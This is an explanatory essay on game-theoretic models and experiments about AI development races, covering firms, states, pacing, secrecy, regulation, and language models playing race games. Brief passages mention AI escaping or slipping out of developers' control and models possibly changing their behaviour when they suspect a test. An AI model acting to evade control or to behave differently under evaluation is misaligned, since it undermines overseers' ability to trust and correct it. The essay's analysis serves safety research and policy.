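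An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and doom is worth −20 to every firm, so AGI is worth building only if the chance of doom is below one third. Suppose also that the chance of doom is 30 per cent if two firms race and 36 per cent if three do. With three firms, even the winner expects to lose 0.8. But a firm that withdrew would still face a 30 per cent chance of doom from the other two, and would expect −6. If it stayed in, with a one-in-three chance of winning, it would expect about −5.1.

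The argument holds only if most of the danger remains after one firm leaves. If withdrawing cut the chance of doom to 24 per cent, the firm's expected payoff from leaving would be −4.8, and it would do better to leave. A small developer can truthfully say that its departure would change very little, but this excuse is weaker for the leading developer, particularly if the others are racing mainly to keep up with it.

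This also explains why a racing firm might ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on all of them without making any of them fall behind. In the two-team example, a rule requiring complete safety would double each team's expected payoff. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide rules therefore need not come only from concern for the public. Established firms could also cite the model in their own interest, since it implies that a market with fewer competitors can be safer.

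Limits on computing power are a common proposal for slowing AI, but in this model they can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical number of firms, it also makes doom more likely, so a limit on resources both delays AGI and makes it safer. Below that number, extra resources make doom less likely because firms can spend more on both safety and capability, so a limit delays AGI but makes it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests restricting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would first have to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, and that depends on what firms privately expect from AGI.

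*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, and estimates how much competition shortens development. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety. This takes 18 months, with the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe cited earlier. If all three followed a common limit on research, set to give them the best joint result, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. Requiring each lab to put 25 per cent into safety, without a limit on research, would reduce the chance only to 54 per cent.

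Those figures depend on the assumption in Gan's calibration that a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the danger at every later stage. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main case, the rivals slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Both results contradict the claim that a company accomplishes nothing by slowing down alone, but neither suggests that going first can replace a rule that binds everyone.

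### Races between states

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have performances *k*₁ and *k*₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the "e" is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50. Cutting corners buys more in a decisive race, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

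Whether secrecy makes a race safer also depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and safer for them not to know when it is above. The benefit of secrecy in a decisive race may be small, because as *m* grows without limit the model becomes Armstrong's, whose formulas give a 49 per cent chance of disaster in this example whether or not states know each other's capabilities.

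Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two dangers with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American leaders could not check this, believed they were far behind, and rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 they had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, had a similar effect for the opposite reason, because it was public proof that a close rival had gone ahead. The cases fit the model, but they are hand-picked, and American leaders would have had reasons to want missiles even with perfect intelligence.

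Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it increased its spending enormously. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that states become more reckless as the end of a race becomes easier to foresee. But the United States had also entered a world war by then, so greater certainty was probably not the only cause of the increase in spending.

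In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states over time. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level in any period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is more likely the closer the deployed version is to the limit of the state's knowledge. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is safe, so both states would gain from waiting if each could count on the other to wait.

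Whether the laggard waits depends on how much it fears losing and on whether it has a real chance of winning. Consider a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. It should gamble when

*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*).

If deploying brings a 20 per cent chance of victory and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the laggard gambles whenever enmity exceeds 0.33. If the chance of victory is only 2 per cent, enmity must exceed 0.83. A laggard that is far behind therefore tends to give up, while one slightly closer may take a desperate risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more careful. The leader may also hurry to end the race before the laggard gambles.

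In Armstrong's model, the closest race is the most dangerous when capabilities are public. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be safer than one with a frustrated but capable laggard, provided that enmity is high. American limits on selling advanced chips to China could therefore make the race safer if they put China out of contention, or more dangerous if they leave it just close enough to gamble on skipping safety. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing simple lessons about widening or narrowing such gaps. They are more confident about reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

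Safety research is a less reliable way to reduce the risk of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state deploys anything if the most powerful version available carries a disaster risk of 21 per cent. If researchers reduce that risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy it, and disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements then help, because they make deployments safer that would happen anyway. Where enmity is high, states are more likely to be taking the risk already, so safety research is more likely to help from the start. A partial advance in safety is therefore most likely to do harm where rivals have been holding back because they fear the technology.

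### Safe and unsafe strategies that spread by imitation

A state or company may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies become common or rare in a population. In the simulation, 100 developers race in pairs. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Developers tend to switch to strategies that have earned more than their own.

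The race lasts a number of rounds, developers earn a small income in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one (*s* now stands for speed) and avoids the cost of precautions. But it has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and it loses a round's income if an inspector catches it.

In a short race the prize is nearly all that matters. Two safe developers get one half each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets (1 − *p*)*s*/2 per unit of time. Both are better off being safe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

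Safe behaviour may not spread at that point, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against one safe and one unsafe opponent, a safe developer gets a total of 1/2, while an unsafe developer gets 3*s*/2 if it avoids a setback. Safety spreads only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

| Speed gained by ignoring safety | Developers do better if all are safe when *p* exceeds | Safety spreads by itself when *p* exceeds |
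|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% |

Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. Developers there would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over, so regulation helps. Above the higher threshold, developers learn to be safe without being forced. Below the lower one, in the "innovation zone", safety rules make developers worse off because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the harm from setbacks. When more than two developers race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety spreads by itself disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to win.

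In a long race the regular income outweighs the distant prize. Safe developers and those who copy their opponents then do well, partly because a developer who cuts corners faces many rounds against opponents who do the same. There is still a dilemma zone, but developers in it are too cautious, so Han and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage risk-taking there and monitor developers less closely.

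The case against regulation depends on how much harm a setback does. In this model, a developer that suffers a setback loses only what it has earned in the race, and Han and colleagues found that spreading the loss among the racers barely changed the results for short races. A disaster that killed people or ended human control would do much more harm than that. Suppose that each developer also lost nine times what it would have earned by being safe. With a speed gain of 50 per cent, the upper edge of the innovation zone would then fall from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. The recommendation to allow risk-taking is therefore plausible for products that might fail, but not for an AI that might escape control.

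A later version by Domingos and Han adds a strategy that starts unsafely and then copies the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the most common strategy is to be always unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, to start unsafely and then copy the opponent when it is 60 per cent, and to start safely and then copy when it is 90 per cent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment that put people into such a race.

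### Results that reverse

These models all assume that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on such winner-takes-all races. Enmity falls as the loser shares more in the winner's success, which is one argument for the windfall clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits. Lower enmity makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous, in Armstrong's model and in both models of states. Of all the recommendations, reducing enmity holds up best when the assumptions change.

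Sharing how advanced an AI system is can intensify a race, but sharing how to build it can slow the race down. In Armstrong's model, two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety wins the race. Gan considers labs that are level because each publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead by going faster, since its rivals immediately have whatever it discovers, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

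The danger from the loser's AI can also either encourage restraint or make a race more dangerous. It encourages restraint when players can choose whether to build, as in the "Harmony" game. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that are certain to take part and share responsibility for a single total risk. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as more of that risk depends on the loser's precautions. Each state then takes fewer precautions because its own would achieve less if it won.

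Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe. If even the most careful team had a probability *r* of causing a disaster, because nobody knew how to remove the last of the danger, every payoff in the model would shrink by the same proportion, so the teams would choose the same precautions as before. In the two-team race with µ = 2 and no information, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to *r*. Reducing it would require waiting until somebody had learned how to lower *r*, or not building at all, and the teams in this model can do neither.

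## A model in which rivals can slow down and speed up

Real developers can wait, and they can change speed in response to a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can do both and ask when the firms would hold back without a government making them.

### Capability, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Speed 1 is racing and speed 0 is a pause, which the firm can end whenever it likes. Capability is the sum of past progress, so over two years a firm that races gains 2 units and a firm that moves at half speed gains 1.

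A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, which is also between 0 and 1. It stands for the most capable AI that people know how to handle, given current alignment research and how prepared institutions are. Disaster can strike at any moment, but only while the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, may grow as that AI gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

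Until then, a firm with capability *A*₁ whose rival has capability *A*₂ earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Research costs nothing, and each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. The firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

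### What pacing is worth

Suppose the firms start level with each other and at the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed *g*, stay at the threshold and run no risk. If both race, their profits grow faster, but they are in danger from then on.

In an example with invented numbers, α − β is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.4, with time in years and a constant hazard above the threshold. The profits of pacing firms grow at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 a year. Subtracting that growth from the discount rate leaves 0.25, so a firm's future profits are worth 1/0.25 = 4.0 times its current annual profit. Racing doubles the growth rate to 0.3 but adds the hazard to the discount rate. A racing firm's future profits are worth 5.0 times its current annual profit if the hazard is 0.10, 4.0 times if it is 0.15, and 2.5 times if it is 0.30.

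Both firms therefore prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 0.15. In general, they prefer it when

hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

This condition is demanding, because a hazard of 0.15 means a 14 per cent chance of disaster in every year of racing. At 0.10 both firms prefer to race, although they face a 39 per cent chance of disaster within five years. In an industry growing so fast that racing would double profits every year, firms concerned with profit alone would prefer pacing only if the yearly chance of disaster was about 29 per cent or more.

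### Why neither firm cheats

The fish farm owners also preferred a clean lake, but they polluted it anyway. Pacing can last only if neither firm gains by breaking away, which depends on how the other would respond.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead pauses or slows down until its rival draws level, if that benefits it more than keeping its lead. Once level, the firms move along the threshold together. If they are slightly above it, they first pause until safety catches up.

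Suppose both firms are pacing and one speeds up. The other sees this at once and races too. Both have the same top speed, so the first firm never gains a lead. With a hazard of 0.20, the race is worth 3.3 to the first firm, while pacing was worth 4.0. The rival's response is credible because catching up raises its profit without adding to the danger, which depends only on the more capable firm.

The earlier two-player models produced a prisoner's dilemma because one side could build while the other held back. Firms cannot do that if they see and match each other's speed immediately. They race when the hazard is below 0.15, because both prefer racing, and can sustain pacing when it is above 0.15.

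Harsher threats do not help at lower hazards, even if each firm vows to race forever after a single violation. A firm can always secure at least the value of a shared race by racing forever, whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it keep to a pace that is worth less to it.

### Why the race can continue anyway

The racing strategy can be an equilibrium even when both firms would prefer to pace. If a firm is level with a rival that will never slow down, slowing down alone puts it behind without reducing the danger, because the rival still takes the leading AI past the threshold.

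A firm with a lead, however, can keep the leading AI on the threshold until its rival catches up. It avoids the hazard during that time but loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. This is more than it would lose if both firms slowed down, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. If the hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival never will, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

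These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three ranges. In the example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.15 and 0.25.

| Hazard a year | What both firms would prefer | Which of the two strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Racing together | Racing |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Pacing together | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing together | Pacing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In a numerical example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader on the threshold gets 0.345 by racing at once. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, it gets about 0.370 according to the published formulas. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, and the model does not determine that expectation.

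The leader secures pacing by giving up its whole lead, which would also be hard to accept in practice. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If so, the United States would have to hold back until China caught up.

### When the firms are already ahead of safety

Pacing is less attractive if the firms have already passed the threshold, because the existing AI remains dangerous while they wait for safety research to catch up. In the example with a hazard of 0.20, two firms that are level do better to pause only if safety will catch up within about seven months. If it will take longer, they race forever even under the pacing strategy. With a hazard of 0.30, they would wait up to 15 months.

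The model assumes a constant hazard, so an AI far above the threshold is no more dangerous than one just above it. Firms already exposed to the hazard lose growth by pausing and gain nothing until the wait is over. If the hazard grew with distance above the threshold, the figures would change, but a pause that starts late would still be longer and riskier than one that starts early.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, one cutoff falls from 0.15 to 0.06 and the other from 0.25 to 0.10. This is because firms that pace along a fast-moving threshold give up less growth.

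Whether faster safety research can eliminate the racing equilibrium depends on how the hazard behaves near the threshold. If the hazard jumps to 0.10 as soon as the firms cross the threshold, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* exceeds 0.8. The hazard may instead start at zero and grow in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold. In that case, when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms, racing gains them little over pacing but also adds little danger, because it takes them only slightly above the threshold. In the example, if each unit of capability above the threshold adds less than 0.05 to the hazard, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

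The race that remains is much safer, though. If each unit adds 0.04, the chance of disaster in ten years of racing is 63 per cent when *g* is 0.5 and about 10 per cent when *g* is 0.95. Safety research could therefore be very valuable even if it never led anyone to slow down.

### Capabilities hidden until deployment

The first version of the model assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. In a second version, a firm's new capabilities therefore stay hidden for a fixed period *L*, after which the firm deploys them. Only deployed capabilities earn profit or create danger.

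A firm that cheats can now race throughout that period while its rival, unaware, keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, the cheater is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can race from then on, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed. In the example, a delay of one year gives the cheater a permanent lead equal to six months of racing, and its profits from then on are about 10 per cent higher than if both firms had started racing together.

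The prospect of discovery can still deter cheating if the delay is short enough. The published formula gives these limits for the example:

| Hazard a year | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | No delay |
| 0.16 | 5 months |
| 0.18 | 16 months |
| 0.20 | 2.6 years |
| 0.24 | 8.3 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore brings back the prisoner's dilemma. With a hazard of 0.18 and a delay of two years, both firms prefer mutual pacing, but each would gain by cheating on it. At or above the higher cutoff, the firms can keep pacing under any delay, because each does better to pace even if its rival would never punish it for cheating. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness makes pacing possible. Between the cutoffs, openness matters because the firms want to pace but need to know that they are not being overtaken. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms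 can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is convenient but doubtful. A company could lose control of a model it had never released, or use the model to speed up its own research. If hidden models were dangerous too, a cheater would face the danger even while its model was hidden, which would make cheating less attractive. But its rival would be in danger without knowing it.

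### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which they called the curse of too much information. Their model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's in what a developer can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once. A team that learns a rival is close is more tempted to take risks, and no team can respond to what the other then does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, so a firm that expects its rival to notice has less reason to accelerate.

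The two models also differ in what rivals learn about each other. Armstrong's teams learn how capable a rival is, which is a matter of chance, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how a rival is behaving, because progress in their model depends only on speed.

The models also treat the prize differently. In Armstrong's race, the winner takes the prize, and teams that know they are level are the most reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line and both firms keep earning, so level firms are best able to pace themselves.

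Whether pacing works probably depends most on whether rivals can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it works because nobody can get ahead by breaking the agreement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of the three labs commits to one fixed level of research, and a voluntary pledge to go slowly fails. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered their cumulative hazard by 0.0025, while a lab choosing for itself would require a reduction of 0.083.

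According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), revealing capabilities reduces risk even where developers cannot respond, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. This suggests that regular inspections early in a race, when developers can still change course, are more likely to help than a sudden disclosure that a rival is about to win.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently and that learn of each other's stop after a random delay. If both are known to be rational, fast enough news ensures that they stop, although each may hold out briefly, hoping the other stops first. If news is slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm's rival would keep racing until it learned that the firm had stopped. But faster detection can also backfire if the firms do not trust each other.

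The result changes if each firm suspects that the other may never stop. The firms could stop together on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news about what the other firm is doing helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because a firm loses little by racing past the agreed date to check that its rival stopped.

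In a numerical example from *Racing to Ruin*, suppose each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news of each other's actions takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 0.6, one firm can stop and expect a willing rival to follow. Such low trust is enough only because the example has a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each period of racing. Still, it shows how a moderate improvement in monitoring could break an agreement to stop on a fixed date. An agreement that lets firms resume would be less fragile, since a firm that stopped and saw its rival continue could start again.

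### Two firms, steady progress and a known hazard

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. With five developers, one that refused to slow down could take the leading AI past the threshold, and the other four would not prevent a disaster by holding back. They would also have to agree on whether to speed up to catch the one that had not slowed down.

Progress in the model is perfectly predictable, so a firm can tell from its rival's capability exactly how fast the rival has been going, and it never mistakes luck for cheating. But real research brings unexpected breakthroughs. A firm that made one while keeping its promise could appear to have cheated, and a rival that responds to every lead by racing might then start a race by accident.

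Both firms also have the same top speed, however far ahead one of them gets. Recursive self-improvement could break this assumption, because a small lead could then grow even after the rival began racing at full speed. The case against cheating depends on the rival being able to keep up, so pacing would be harder to sustain once AI did most of the research.

The model assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same rate whether the firms race or pause. In practice, safety researchers may need more capable AI models to study, as Amodei argued. If safety research stalled during a pause, the firms would have nothing to wait for. If they could instead move staff and computing power from capability research to safety, a pause would be shorter and more attractive than in the model.

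Finally, both firms in the model know how the hazard depends on capability and agree about it. If one firm were not worried enough, it would prevent a joint slowdown, as in the LessWrong model. The hazard in the model also disappears when safety catches up. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. A high but constant risk of this kind does not help end the race, because stopping does not reduce it. Raising the risk can even prolong the race, since firms that expect to be destroyed anyway have less future profit to protect.

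## Experiments with people, language models and simulated crises

In formal models, competitors work out which choice is best for them and then make it. Executives and officials may instead misjudge a risk, copy a rival or act out of pride. Researchers have looked for such behaviour by putting people and AI systems into simulated races.

### A two-company race for small prizes

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and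 the other 0.6. Each player could see the other's past choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further then won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level.

Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all their points. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

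Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The planned comparison, between 60 and 90 per cent, showed no difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice among six bets, did not predict how they raced.

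The lack of any difference between the two higher risks is surprising, because the payoffs were very different. The published formulas give these average points for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

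At a maximum of 10 per cent, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum between about 13 and 51 per cent, which Domingos and Han did not try. At 60 and 90 per cent, it is a stag hunt. A player choosing one policy for the whole race should be safe at 60 per cent only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will be safe too, while at 90 per cent being 3 per cent sure is enough.

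Players therefore seem to have responded only weakly to the payoffs. They chose safety in over a third of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, although it cost them money, and were unsafe in over half when the maximum was 90 per cent, although being unsafe usually ruined the winner. Mixing the two choices can make sense, because a player who is unsafe once in nine rounds beats a rival who is always safe, and takes only a 10 per cent risk even when the maximum is 90 per cent. But that does not explain why people were unsafe in so many more rounds.

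The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of an unsafe choice were a little more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make them later, though this link was weaker.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe than the player who was ahead. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses before collecting the data, and they caution that the results do not establish cause and effect.

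The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and an executive with a company at stake might be more careful or more competitive than the players. They also could not talk, make agreements or inspect each other, so the experiment shows how people react to a rival they can watch, but not whether they would keep a promise to slow down.

A more serious difference from the AI race is that the setback hit only the winner. Players who feared it could fall behind on purpose and keep the points from each round, whereas nobody can escape a loss of control over AI by coming second. People might race harder without that option, but they might also hold back more if their recklessness could ruin someone else.

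### The same race with language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 follow-up that Domingos and Han also worked on, tested language models on the game. Seven played the two-company race: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most of these are small, cheap versions of their makers' models. Each played 30 races against a copy of itself.

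In the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54 per cent. The more cautious models were GPT-5-nano at 17 per cent, Sonnet 5 at 22 and Opus 5 at 33, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83. The language models also responded differently to the maximum risk, as these shares of unsafe choices show:

| Language model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
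|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. Its average unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it was nearly always safe at 60 per cent too. It came closer than any other player, human or AI, to the best choices given the payoffs.

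People varied much more than any one language model. When the researchers sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, they found all eleven among people, but every race Opus 5 played fitted one of two. A language model can therefore match people on average and still be a poor stand-in for them. A simulation that used copies of one such model to represent several companies would probably miss the disagreements that make real races hard to predict.

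Only the two OpenAI models played races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily as companies were added, but this is a weak test because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

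The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Six versions described the company's executive differently, from very cautious to very fond of risk. In the language models given all six, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore largely decide whether the simulated companies race.

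It is also unclear how well the language models followed the game. The researchers asked an older and smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story then changed Qwen's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. A stronger language model would probably do better, but these results are a reason to check that it can follow the game before interpreting its choices as a strategy.

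### Textbook games in realistic settings

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a much wider range of conflicts. They began with 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 that involved several parties, matched them to six standard games and wrote a scenario for each match. It then graded its own scenarios and rejected about 15 per cent, leaving 1,535. Nearly a third are prisoner's dilemmas, and most of the rest are games of chicken or stag hunts.

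In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival country faces the same choice. The scenario describes the consequences in words instead of numbers. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, chose to deploy quickly, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

Fifteen language models each played both sides of each game. They failed to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff 39 per cent of the time. They reached it in 77 per cent of the games of chicken, 57 per cent of the stag hunts and 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. The models varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Opus 4.5 reached it 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

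Cobben and colleagues then added a description of one of five arrangements to the instructions and tested six of the language models again. A trusted mediator, who privately recommends a move to each side, raised the share of best outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. In games of chicken, collisions rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. When a language model learned that the other side was going to give way, it often drove straight on.

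These arrangements existed only as text, and nobody enforced them. The mediator may have succeeded partly because language models readily follow recommendations from a source described as trustworthy. A government given the same advice about its most valuable technology would want to know who the mediator was and what the mediator had told its rival.

Language models might also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check the written reasoning of ten models, and it found signs that they had noticed a test and adjusted their behaviour in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This check cannot detect suspicions that a model did not write down, and it does not rule out that a model recognises a prisoner's dilemma from its training and gives a familiar answer. Two human readers given 30 of the scenarios without payoffs agreed on the game in 26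 of them, so the games are not hard to recognise.

The scenarios are useful for comparing language models and for finding instructions that change their choices. They provide less evidence about whether an AI race can be restrained, because the players in each game are equals who play only once, and many of the scenarios are about other risks. They would be more directly relevant if companies or armies let language models make such decisions.

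### Experts in a simulated crisis

Exercises with experts have more realistic players and looser rules. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a simulated crisis designed by the research organisation RAND. Players advising the American president learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

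The simulated crisis is one of a series whose players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the series has had 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run takes two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run.

The players in the China scenario disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players who expected a lasting advantage from being first wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures. That could easily lead to acceleration without enough thought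 about the risks, because someone would normally weigh them during those procedures.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies. They also wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a company or a rival country had AGI. Without that ability, officials have to decide how to respond to an unverified claim from a company asking for help, or to an intelligence report about a programme that may miss its deadline.

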